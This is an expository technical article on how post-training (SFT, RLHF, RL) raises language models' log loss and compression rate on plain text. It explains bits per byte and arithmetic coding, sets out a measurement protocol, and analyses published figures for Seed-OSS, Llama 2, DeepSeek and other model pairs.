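# Does post-training make language models worse at predicting text? Measuring, explaining and reducing the alignment tax on likelihood and compression

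## Background: predicting text, compressing text and training an assistant

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The assistant is far more useful to most people, but it is usually worse than the base model at predicting ordinary documents. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, so the assistant is usually worse at compressing those documents too.

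### Scoring a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word with the space before it, and sometimes a fragment of a word. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Sampling from these probabilities produces new text. To score an existing text, we run the model on it and record the probability it gives at each position to the token that comes next.

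Skeptric's tutorial *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) does this with GPT-2 XL and a short passage about scientists who find a herd of unicorns in the Andes. The passage ends with "the unicorns spoke perfect English." The table below shows GPT-2 XL's probabilities, each given everything earlier in the passage. The last column converts them to bits.

| Token | Probability p | −log2 p (bits) |
|---|---|---|
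| the | 44.24% | 1.18 |
| unic | 31.00% | 1.69 |
| orns | 99.71% | 0.004 |
| spoke | 0.0106% | 13.21 |
| perfect | 0.52% | 7.59 |
| English | 66.30% | 0.59 |
| . | 39.75% | 1.33 |

Once "unic" has appeared, "orns" is almost certain to follow, so it takes almost no bits to encode. The token "spoke" is surprising and accounts for just over half of the 25.6-bit total.

The probability of the whole clause is the product of the seven probabilities, about one in 50 million. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which does not shrink towards zero on long texts. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the log loss, which here is 25.6 / 7, or 3.66 bits per token. Most software uses natural logarithms and would print 2.53 instead. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) points out that changing the base only multiplies the loss by a constant.

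Perplexity expresses the same quantity without the logarithm. Here it is 2^3.66, or about 12.6, so GPT-2 XL's average uncertainty on this clause was equivalent to a uniform choice among 12.6 tokens. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257.

Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer cuts up the text. A tokenizer with longer tokens has fewer predictions to make, each of them harder, so its perplexity can be higher even if the total number of bits is the same. Bits per byte gets round this by dividing the total by something that no tokenizer can alter, the size of the text in bytes:

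bits per byte = (sum of −log2 p over all tokens) / (number of bytes)

The clause takes up 36 bytes, including the space before it, so the result is 0.71 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed text. Some authors instead report the compressed size as a share of the original size, which is easy to confuse with bits per byte. Skeptric, for example, reports 0.104 "bits per byte" for the full passage, but this figure is a compression ratio because the calculation divides by eight one extra time.

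*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) deliberately uses the compression ratio. It scored 80 models on newly published text collected in July 2026. Of the 25 models it features, Gemma-4-31B had the best overall average, 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte. The same model needs about 0.73 bits per byte for English fiction and 0.25 for C++ code, so any single figure for how much post-training worsens prediction will depend on the mix of documents tested.

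### Why a better predictor makes a smaller file

A technique called arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text into a file whose length is almost exactly the number of bits calculated in the table.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. It keeps the stretch for the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this until the text ends. In the unicorn passage, the first token, "In", has a probability of 1.69% and occupies the stretch from 0.2803 to 0.2972. The next token, "a", narrows this to 0.2804 to 0.2827. By the end of the passage, the interval is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ wide, which is the probability of the entire text. Any number inside it identifies the passage. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions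 and recovers each token by finding which stretch contains the number.

Singling out an interval of width w takes about −log2 w bits, so a token of probability p adds about −log2 p bits to the file. Halving the probability adds one more bit. In theory the passage needs 197 bits, or 59.4 decimal digits, and Skeptric found a 60-digit number that encodes it. Stored as plain characters, the same text takes 1,848 bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) report in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message, however long it is. They add that a language model's usual training loss is the expected compressed size, so pretraining amounts to training a compressor.

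The drawback of saving disk space this way is that the recipient needs the model. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia data to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Counting the model's weights as part of the archive raised the 8.9% to 1,409%. The weights hardly matter when comparing a base model with its own assistant version, because the two normally have the same number of parameters and the weights add the same amount to both sides. The comparison doesn't require writing a file either, since summing −log2 p gives the ideal length directly.

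### The identity behind the measurements

Even a perfect model could not compress text to nothing, because writers have real choices about what to put next. Let P be the distribution that the text comes from and Q the model's distribution. The expected code length then splits in two:

E[−log2 Q(x)] = E[−log2 P(x)] + E[log2 (P(x) / Q(x))] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Here E is the average over texts x drawn from P. The first term, H(P), is the entropy of the text. It depends only on P, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length. The second term is the KL divergence, the average extra length from using a code built for Q on text drawn from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

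Suppose two words are equally likely at some point in a document. A model that gives each of them 50% has a loss of one bit whichever word appears. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.15 bits when the favoured word appears and 3.32 bits when the other does, for an average of 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits is the second model's KL divergence, and it comes entirely from overconfidence.

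The split is standard in work on how loss falls with scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets its loss curves this way, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds a theory on it. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) calls the KL term "excess entropy" and stresses that nobody can compute it from a corpus and a model's loss, because the entropy of human text is unknown.

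Comparing two models removes the difficulty. Score the same text with the base model and with its post-trained version, subtract, and the entropy cancels:

prediction cost = KL(P ‖ Q_post) − KL(P ‖ Q_base) = E[log2 (Q_base(x) / Q_post(x))]

Dividing this by the number of bytes gives the rise in bits per byte on plain text, meaning ordinary documents without any chat format. Every quantity in the last expression is measurable. The rise could in principle be negative if post-training used material close to the test documents.

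Judging whether a rise in loss is large still depends on the unknown entropy of language. Arora and Goyal quote the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, in which the loss per token is 1.61 nats (units of natural logarithm) plus two terms that shrink as model size and training data grow. They interpret the 1.61 as the entropy of language. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two terms add up to only about 0.25 nats. A rise of 0.05 nats would increase the total loss by less than 3%, but it would increase the part that a better model could remove by a fifth. These proportions are rough because the 1.61 depends on the tokenizer and on an extrapolation to infinite scale, but percentages of total loss clearly understate the change.

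### From base model to assistant

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates what post-training does by giving two models the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied the name and then continued with text about Jeb Bush, an executive order and the calendar year 2009. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped. Tülu's response is the better answer, but the base model's is arguably the better prediction of how a web page containing those words would continue. Log loss on plain text measures how well a model predicts such continuations.

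Post-training usually has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on example conversations. It uses the same loss function as pretraining, but developers normally mask the prompts, so the model learns to predict only the assistant's responses.

The next stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs to favour the response people chose.

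The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. It raises the probability of outputs that pass the check.

None of these stages rewards the model for predicting plain text. SFT comes closest, since it trains next-token prediction, but only on a narrow and unusual kind of document. The drift penalty in RLHF is also a KL divergence, but it runs in the other direction. It compares the two models only on responses that the new model writes to prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the new model predicts a newspaper article or a novel. An optional term that does reward the likelihood of pretraining text appeared early, in the work on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

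Real training recipes are more complicated than this outline. For the Tülu 3 models, Lambert reports about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through a small SFT stage, large-scale reinforcement learning, a second SFT stage on about 800,000 samples, and a mixed round of reinforcement learning. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, finish with a kind of distillation in which one student model generates its own outputs and learns from many specialist teachers. This step rewards the student for agreeing with the teachers on those outputs, so it again doesn't reward predicting plain text.

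### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

What a model loses in this process is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who work on AI safety still use the term broadly. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats lost performance separately and proposes measuring it by the additional computation needed to recover it. If an aligned model needs two attempts at a task that the unaligned model completes in one, the tax is 100%.

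Experimenters have mostly used "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean lower scores on tasks. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen example conversations before their test questions to induce helpful behaviour, and checked whether this lowered scores. The small models got worse at Python programming, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, which tests guessing the last word of a passage. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the term to drops on reading comprehension, commonsense and translation benchmarks. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the term this way, defining the loss as the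 average benchmark score of a reference model minus that of the aligned model.

The other meaning is worse likelihood on plain text, the prediction cost defined above. Authors switch between the two meanings without saying so. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) states that RLHF models "forget basic language modeling" and cites Ouyang and colleagues in support, but the drops that Ouyang and colleagues reported were in scores on existing benchmarks.

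A model's log loss can easily change without affecting its score on a multiple-choice test, which depends only on which option the model ranks highest. For example, if its confidence in every answer rises from 60% to 95%, its score stays the same, but log loss reflects the full change. Leike's way of measuring the tax doesn't work for log loss either, because a second attempt doesn't make a given document more probable.

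*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models which compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks. Tan and colleagues compared base models, which are trained to predict text, and report a strong association between compression and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These correlations are a reason to expect an assistant's task scores to fall when its log loss rises, but they do not show that this must happen, because the assistant has since been trained towards a different goal.

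People arguing about the tax also tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether post-training makes prediction worse, which scoring the same documents with both models settles. The second is whether the decline is permanent. A higher log loss could mean that the model has lost knowledge of ordinary text, or that the knowledge is intact and only the output probabilities are distorted, in which case a simple correction might undo much of the decline. The third is whether the decline is necessary. Even if no correction can reverse it in today's assistants, it might be a result of how developers happen to train them, and a different recipe might produce an equally helpful and safe model without it.

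## Measuring the loss on plain text, and how large it is

The result of scoring the same documents with a base model and the assistant trained from it depends on several seemingly minor settings. A careless choice of these settings can shift the result by as much as post-training does.

### The procedure

1. Take a post-trained model and the exact base model that its developers started from. A base model from another series, or an older one from the same series, won't do, because differences in pretraining would get mixed up with the effect of post-training.
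2. Collect documents that people published after the developers had finished training both models. The assistant sets the cutoff date, since post-training data can be months newer than pretraining data.
3. Cut each document to a common length and give both models the same excerpt.
4. Feed in the excerpt as it stands, without a chat template (the markers that normally show an assistant where each turn of a conversation begins and ends). The first token has nothing before it, so either skip it, as Yuan and colleagues do, or start both models with the same beginning-of-text marker.
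5. Discard unused vocabulary entries before applying the softmax. Most models produce slightly more raw scores than their tokenizers have tokens, which leaves room for later additions and makes the computation more efficient. No document can contain these phantom tokens, so any probability they receive is wasted. If they took 1% of it, every real token would cost an extra 0.0145 bits.
6. Convert the raw scores to 32-bit numbers and set the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, to 1. Lower values suit text generation but distort the measurement: at 0.7, the loss of Qwen3-8B-Base on Yuan and colleagues' test corpus goes from 0.68 to 0.75 bits per byte.
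7. Work out the bits per byte for each model and subtract the base model's figure from the assistant's.

Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds any score between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125. Converting the scores to 32-bit afterwards can't restore the lost digits, but it stops the softmax and the long sum from adding further rounding errors.

The test leaves out the chat template because the aim is to measure how well the assistant still does the base model's job, and the base model never had a template. This may seem unfair to the assistant, which rarely sees a bare document once post-training begins. Unlike the phantom entries, though, the template's special tokens should stay in the vocabulary, because the probability the assistant gives them is an effect of post-training and belongs in the total. If the assistant gives a 10% probability to ending its turn after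 a sentence and the article continues, only 90% is left for real continuations, which adds 0.15 bits at that position.

Excerpt length has a large effect on the measured loss. Tan and colleagues tracked how compression improves over the first 32 kilobytes of scientific papers. For Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each doubling of the distance from the start lowered the loss by about 0.034 bits per byte. From the second kilobyte to the final 16 kilobytes, the loss fell by 0.136 bits per byte, about as much as the largest increase in loss for an assistant calculated below.

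The improvement cancels out of a paired comparison only if both models benefit equally from context, and they may not. An assistant given an article without a conversation might predict badly at first and recover after a few paragraphs reveal the kind of text. Short excerpts would then overstate the increase in loss on long documents. Tan and colleagues spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes to compare models at the same position in a document, and the same technique would show whether an assistant catches up.

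### Uncheatable Eval as a protocol

Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark, *Uncheatable Eval*, for base models, but its document preparation works equally well for comparing a model before and after post-training. The July 2026 edition has 7,000 samples, 500 in each of 14 categories. Four categories cover general text: English fiction, news, and encyclopedia articles in English and in other languages. Five cover scientific papers, divided by field, and five cover code and its documentation.

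The pipeline removes samples that are too short or contain odd character sequences, and uses hashing to find and drop near-duplicates. It also converts the text to one standard Unicode form, so that two encodings of the same accented letter do not count as different text. It balances the languages in the non-English encyclopedia articles so that no one language dominates the score.

A token limit may allow more text under one tokenizer than under another. Tan and colleagues therefore shorten each sample until it fits within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that every model receives exactly the same characters.

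The score for each category is the total number of bits divided by the total size of the text, so long samples count for more. The overall score is the plain average of the 14 category scores. Qwen3-8B-Base has an overall compression rate of 6.80%, which is 0.068 × 8 = 0.544 bits per byte. An assistant whose rate was one percentage point higher than its base model's would need 0.08 more bits per byte.

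Tan and colleagues do not score assistants, on the grounds that compression does not measure the instruction-following skills that post-training adds. This is a good reason not to rank assistants by compression, but running an assistant on the same 7,000 samples could still show how much of its ability to predict text it has lost.

Absolute scores can't be compared across tests. Qwen3-8B-Base scores 0.544 bits per byte on this benchmark and 0.679 on Yuan and colleagues' mixed corpus, which uses other documents and cuts them at 1,024 tokens. This gap of 0.135 has nothing to do with post-training. Taking an assistant's score from one test and its base model's score from the other would produce a large, spurious increase in loss or hide a real one.

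### How the comparison goes wrong

Post-training normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged apart from a few special tokens, so bits per token is a fair way to compare a base model with its post-trained version. It can mislead when we compare how much post-training raises the loss in different model families, or when we use an unrelated model as a yardstick. On Yuan and colleagues' corpus, Qwen3-8B-Base predicts the text slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B, with a loss of 0.679 bits per byte to Llama's 0.687. Yet Qwen's loss per token is higher, at 2.868 bits to Llama's 2.822, because its tokens cover more text, an average of 4.23 bytes each compared with 4.11 for Llama.

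Contamination, meaning that the test documents were in a model's training data, can bias the measured increase in loss from post-training in either direction. If the documents were in the pretraining data, the base model has an advantage in predicting them, and post-training may reduce it. The measured increase then includes some forgetting of particular texts and will be too high for new ones. If the documents, or close variants of them, were in the post-training data, the measured increase will be too low. Using new text reduces both risks but, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't remove them. Developers' stated cutoff dates may be incomplete, a newly published page can repeat much older text, and a public test set becomes less trustworthy with every model released after it.

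The "base" model may also not be a pure base model. Some developers mix synthetic instruction data into pretraining, so the model they release has already been trained on data like that used in post-training. If this data has already raised the model's loss on plain text, subtracting that loss from the post-trained model's loss will miss part of the increase. The Seed-OSS models discussed below allow a check on this in one case.

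Developers often don't release the base model needed for comparison. Yuan and colleagues give OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4 as examples. They also list the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3, which use only part of their parameters for each token, but at least one of these has a released base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which Tan and colleagues scored at 6.52%. For proprietary assistants, outsiders usually have neither the base weights nor the post-trained weights. The available measurements therefore come from models whose developers publish both versions, and these models may not be typical.

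### Llama 2 and OLMo

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first study devoted to this comparison. It compares Meta's Llama 2 base models with two assistants built on them, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2. It also compares the Allen Institute's OLMo base models with their post-trained version. Li and colleagues group all three assistants together as RLHF models.

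The test covered nine collections of text. Three were standard sources of pretraining data: C4 (a large crawl of web pages), arXiv papers and Wikipedia. Two contained documents newer than the models: recent arXiv papers and BBC news stories. The other four were the kind of data developers use in post-training: the instruction set Humpback, the volunteer-written conversations of OASST1, and Anthropic's two collections of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

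The post-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on all the texts. This is unsurprising for the web pages and encyclopedia articles, since post-training doesn't reward predicting them. But perplexity also rose on the newer papers and news stories, which the base models cannot have memorised because they were written after those models were trained. The loss of memorised text therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the increase.

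The result for the conversations is harder to explain, because one would expect a model trained on conversations to predict them better than a model trained on the web at large. Li and colleagues attribute it to RLHF rewarding high-scoring replies rather than imitation of existing conversations. A person answering a question about stress might begin in hundreds of sensible ways, and a model that nearly always uses a few reliable openings will give the others too little probability, even if its own answers read well. Formatting could also contribute, because an assistant is trained on conversations in its own template and may be worse at predicting a transcript laid out differently.

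The same study found that RLHF models are much better than base models at predicting text they have generated themselves. Assistants now write a good deal of new text, and the more of it a test set of recent documents contains, the less post-training will appear to harm prediction. Code datasets are especially prone to this problem. NextCoder, one of the five datasets that Yuan and colleagues use to compare base models, consists of programs written by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it would be a poor choice for measuring how much worse an assistant has become at predicting text.

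Li and colleagues establish the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. They report changes in per-token perplexity, so their results for Llama 2 and OLMo can't be compared directly. They also tested only a few model families, all from 2023 and 2024. In further experiments, they retrained the models and ranked the possible next tokens to test whether the ability to predict text is recoverable.

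### Seed-OSS and the newer models

Yuan and colleagues extended the comparison to more recent models. Their main interest was efficiency, which they measure with a score called information capacity:

IC = (C − NLL + b) / log2 N

C is the average size of a token's text in bits, and NLL is the log loss in bits per token. N is the number of arithmetic operations the model needs per token. The constant b depends on the test corpus and is chosen so that small and large models of the same series get similar scores. It is −24 for the mixed corpus, which has 200,000 samples from books, web pages, code and published papers.

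Across model families, information capacity mostly reflects the tokenizer. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation above 0.98 between information capacity and the average amount of text per token. This doesn't matter when comparing a base model with its assistant, because both have the same C, b and N, so any difference in their information capacity comes from the log loss alone.

Post-training lowered the score, and lowered it more in the latest models, such as the Qwen3 series. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the more elaborate reinforcement learning that newer models go through, but comparing the first and last versions of a model cannot separate the effect of that stage from the effects of the others.

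Their most useful case is Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, because the company released three versions of it. One is a base model pretrained without instruction data, one is a base model with such data in the mix, and the third is the finished assistant, called Instruct. Yuan and colleagues give the information capacity of all three. To turn these scores into log loss, we can rearrange the formula:

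NLL = C + b − IC × log2 N

A Seed-OSS token covers 32.94 bits (4.12 bytes) of text on average. The model uses 64.0 billion operations per token, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 35.90. For the standard base model, this gives 32.94 − 24 − 0.17628 × 35.90 = 2.61 bits per token. Yuan and colleagues report 2.612 for this model elsewhere, so the rearranged formula works. For the assistant, it gives 32.94 − 24 − 0.15995 × 35.90 = 3.20 bits per token.

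| Seed-OSS-36B version | Information capacity | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, without instruction data | 0.17633 | 2.61 | 0.63 |
| Base, with instruction data | 0.17628 | 2.61 | 0.63 |
| Instruct | 0.15995 | 3.20 | 0.78 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. They show that log loss rose by 0.14 bits per byte, or 22%. Information capacity fell by only 9%, so a reader of the original scores could easily underestimate the rise in loss.

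Comparing the two Seed-OSS base models shows that adding instruction data to pretraining raised the loss by about 0.002 bits per token, roughly 1/300 of the increase from post-training. The standard base model is therefore a fair baseline, at least for Seed-OSS. Other developers haven't released a base model without such data, so outsiders can't repeat the check on their models.

A rise of 0.14 bits per byte is large by the standards of pretraining. After post-training, a 36-billion-parameter model predicts ordinary text slightly worse than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model about one twentieth of its size that scores 0.77 bits per byte on the same corpus. Llama-3.2-3B does better than both, at 0.75.

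The scaling curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to their 80 base models leads to a similar answer. It predicts the compression rate, in percent, from the number of parameters P in billions:

CR = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

The curve gives 6.46% for 36 billion parameters. Adding 0.14 bits per byte, or 1.78 percentage points, raises this to 8.24%, which the curve gives for a model with about 1.4 billion parameters. This is only a rough check, because it applies an increase measured on one corpus to another.

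The increase in loss from post-training looks even larger next to the gain from more pretraining data. Alibaba trained Qwen2-72B on about 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-72B, which has the same architecture, on about 18 trillion. The newer model's loss on the mixed corpus is only 0.011 bits per token lower. Post-training raised Seed-OSS's loss by about fifty times that amount. Extra data does little for a model that has already seen 7 trillion tokens, but the comparison gives an idea of how hard such gains are to achieve at this scale.

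Seed-OSS is a single model from 2025, so its figure may not be typical of assistants in general. Yuan and colleagues also don't restrict their mixed corpus to documents newer than the models, so the base versions may have benefited somewhat from having seen parts of it before.

### What a map of a thousand models adds

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of measurements, although its purpose was to show which language models resemble each other. It records the log-likelihood that each of 1,018 models assigns to each of 10,000 excerpts, about a kilobyte long, from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. It then represents each model by its list of 10,000 log-likelihoods and places models with similar lists close together on a map.

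Base models and their chat versions can be far apart. The distance between DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version is 0.364 bits per byte. The same base model is only 0.194 from the base version of DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which has a different architecture. In a family tree of the 100 most downloaded models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat are next to each other, and the two Llama 2 base models are next to each other in a different part of the tree. Lighter fine-tuning moves a model much less. One version of Llama 3 8B that an independent developer trained on preference data is 0.010 bits per byte from the original.

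It is tempting to read 0.364 bits per byte as the amount by which the chat version predicts text worse. It isn't that, even though the unit is the same. The distance estimates the KL divergence between the two models, which concerns text that one of them generates, while prediction cost concerns text that people wrote. Oyama and colleagues estimate the divergence as half the variance, across excerpts, of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods:

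KL(p1, p2) ≈ ½ Var[log p1(x) − log p2(x)]

A variance does not depend on the average. If a chat model needed exactly 40 nats more than its base model for every excerpt, it would be a clearly worse predictor, but the variance and the distance would both be zero. If it instead needed 20 nats more for half of the excerpts and 20 fewer for the other half, its average loss would equal the base model's, but the variance would be 400 and the distance 200 nats per excerpt, or about 0.30 bits per byte.

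The preprint of *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) lists each model's mean log-likelihood in nats per excerpt. Changing the sign and multiplying by 0.001484 converts this to a loss in bits per byte. Subtracting the base model's loss from the post-trained model's gives the change in loss, which the table below shows for a selection of pairs.

| Base model | Post-trained version | Base, bits per byte | Post-trained, bits per byte | Change |
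|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | Instruct | 0.864 | 0.860 | −0.003 |
| Code Llama 7B | Instruct | 0.886 | 0.887 | +0.001 |
| OPT 1.3B | OPT-IML-Max | 1.040 | 1.057 | +0.017 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Instruct | 0.841 | 0.881 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | RL | 0.841 | 0.901 | +0.060 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | Chat | 0.820 | 0.882 | +0.062 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | BLOOMZ | 0.896 | 0.968 | +0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Chat | 0.792 | 0.874 | +0.082 |
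| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Instruct | 1.067 | 1.165 | +0.099 |
| Pythia 12B | Dolly v2 | 0.705 | 0.841 | +0.136 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | SFT | 0.822 | 0.995 | +0.173 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | RL | 0.822 | 0.998 | +0.176 |

Post-training raises DeepSeek LLM 7B's loss on plain text by 0.062 bits per byte, about a sixth of the distance on the map. For most of the other chat and instruction-tuned models, the increase is between 0.04 and 0.10. DeepSeek-Prover, which specializes in writing formal mathematical proofs, has the largest increase. Nearly all of it came during supervised fine-tuning, whereas reinforcement learning accounts for about a third of the increase for DeepSeekMath, so how much each stage contributes depends on the model.

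The two Code Llama models are the exception, with almost no change at 7B and a slight improvement at 13B. Meta made their base models by training Llama 2 further on code, so instruction data written in ordinary prose may have shifted them slightly back towards general text. The two models show that a developer can turn a base model into an instruction-following one without measurably harming its average prediction on a mixed corpus.

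The Pythia row is a good example of contamination. EleutherAI pretrained Pythia on the Pile, the source of the test excerpts, and Pythia has the lowest loss of any base model in the table, even though some of the others are far better models. Dolly is Pythia fine-tuned on instructions. Some of its 0.136 increase in loss probably arose because fine-tuning reduced the advantage Pythia got from training on the Pile, and the increase might well be smaller on new text.

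Other features of the data have the opposite effect. Oyama and colleagues raised the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a floor to keep a few extreme values from dominating the map. This probably hides some of the worst failures of the post-trained models. They also computed the log-likelihoods in 16-bit precision and used much shorter excerpts than *Uncheatable Eval*. Apart from Dolly, the general assistants in the table lose less than Seed-OSS, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that newer models lose more. But the gap between 0.06 and 0.14 supports that finding only weakly, because the corpora and settings are so different.

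Random error is negligible with 10,000 excerpts. The distance of 0.364 between the two DeepSeek models corresponds to a standard deviation of 22 nats in the difference between their log-likelihoods. Averaging over the excerpts reduces the uncertainty to about 0.22 nats, or 0.0003 bits per byte. Even 500 excerpts would be enough to estimate the difference in loss to within a few thousandths of a bit per byte. The choice of text and settings could still make the estimate misleading.

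Oyama and colleagues also mixed the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another assistant built on Llama 2, in 36 proportions. The average log-likelihood of each mixture lay close to a straight line between those of the models it combined. Prediction therefore changes gradually from base model to assistant, roughly in proportion to how far the weights have moved, rather than collapsing at some point along the way.

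The average and standard deviation of the difference in loss also show how evenly the damage is spread across excerpts. DeepSeek's chat model needs an average of 42 nats more than its base model per excerpt from the Pile, with the standard deviation of 22 given above. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the chat model is worse on about 97% of excerpts. For Code Llama 7B, the average is 1 nat and the standard deviation is about 10. By the same estimate, the Instruct model is better than its base model on nearly half of the excerpts, and its small gains and losses mostly cancel out.

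## Is the ability lost or only hidden?

Post-training can raise a model's log loss on ordinary documents in three ways, and each has its own test.

- Overconfidence. The model ranks the possible next tokens about as well as before but gives the favourites too much probability. To test for this, rescale its probabilities with a single temperature and see how much of the extra loss disappears.
- Wrong context. The model can still predict ordinary documents, but its probabilities suit a different kind of text, such as a chat. To test for this, make the kind of document obvious and see whether the gap to the base model closes.
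- Forgetting. Training has overwritten part of what the base model had learned. To test for this, train both models further on the same plain text and see how quickly the post-trained one catches up, if it does.

Researchers have run some version of each test, though seldom on plain text.

### The temperature test

Let L(T) be a model's log loss on a set of documents at temperature T, and let T* be the temperature that makes the loss lowest. Then

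overconfidence part = L(1) − L(T*)

If we also compute the overconfidence part for the base model, we can split the gap in prediction loss between the two models into the difference between their overconfidence parts and the gap that remains when each model runs at its own best temperature.

A toy example shows what the split can and can't detect. Suppose three tokens could come next, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A perfect model has a loss of 1.49 bits, the entropy of this distribution. A second model has learned the same probabilities but runs at temperature 0.5, which squares them and rescales the results to sum to one. A third model swaps the probabilities of the first two tokens.

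| Model | Probabilities | Extra bits at T = 1 | Best temperature | Extra bits at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.09 | 2 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 0.09 |

Doubling the temperature restores the sharpened model completely. A higher temperature also helps the swapped model, although its fault is the order of the tokens. Flattening its probabilities to about 0.33, 0.38 and 0.30 reduces the loss from that mistake, but leaves the model barely better than one that gives all three tokens equal probability, which uses 0.10 extra bits. Some of the improvement attributed to correcting overconfidence can therefore come from hedging against errors of knowledge. The extra bits that remain at the best temperature are more informative, because no rescaling can remove them.

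Comparing a model's average loss with the average entropy of its own predictions at the same positions shows whether to raise or lower the temperature. One scoring run gives both numbers. At T = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to 1/T equals the loss minus the entropy, so if the loss is higher, raising the temperature will help. The sharpened model has a loss of 1.58 bits and an entropy of 1.23 bits, while both are 1.49 bits for the perfect model.

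Yuan and colleagues tested a higher temperature as well as the 0.7 mentioned earlier. Qwen3-8B-Base needed 3.169 bits per token at 0.7, 2.868 at 1 and 3.048 at 1.3. A temperature of 1 was the best of the three for all 14 models they tested, as expected, since pretraining minimises log loss at that temperature. All 14 were base models, though, so the results don't show how overconfident any assistant is on plain text.

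These measurements do help with interpreting an assistant's loss. A base model seems to gain very little from rescaling, so almost any loss from overconfidence in its assistant version must come from post-training. Sharpening these models' predictions by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised their loss by between 0.29 and 0.44 bits per token. Post-training raised the loss of Seed-OSS-36B by about 0.59 bits per token. If its assistant were just a sharpened copy of the base model, the temperature would probably have to be well below 0.7.

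Fitting the temperature takes little data because it is a single number. *EpiCaR* (2026) fits it by minimising log loss on 500 held-out examples. It then recomputes the calibration error, which separates models that only need rescaling from those whose confidence is wrong in a more complicated way. The same procedure works for plain text if the temperature is fitted on one set of documents and the model is scored on another.

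### Calibration before and after post-training

Most evidence of overconfidence comes from question answering. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Each group is weighted by its number of answers.

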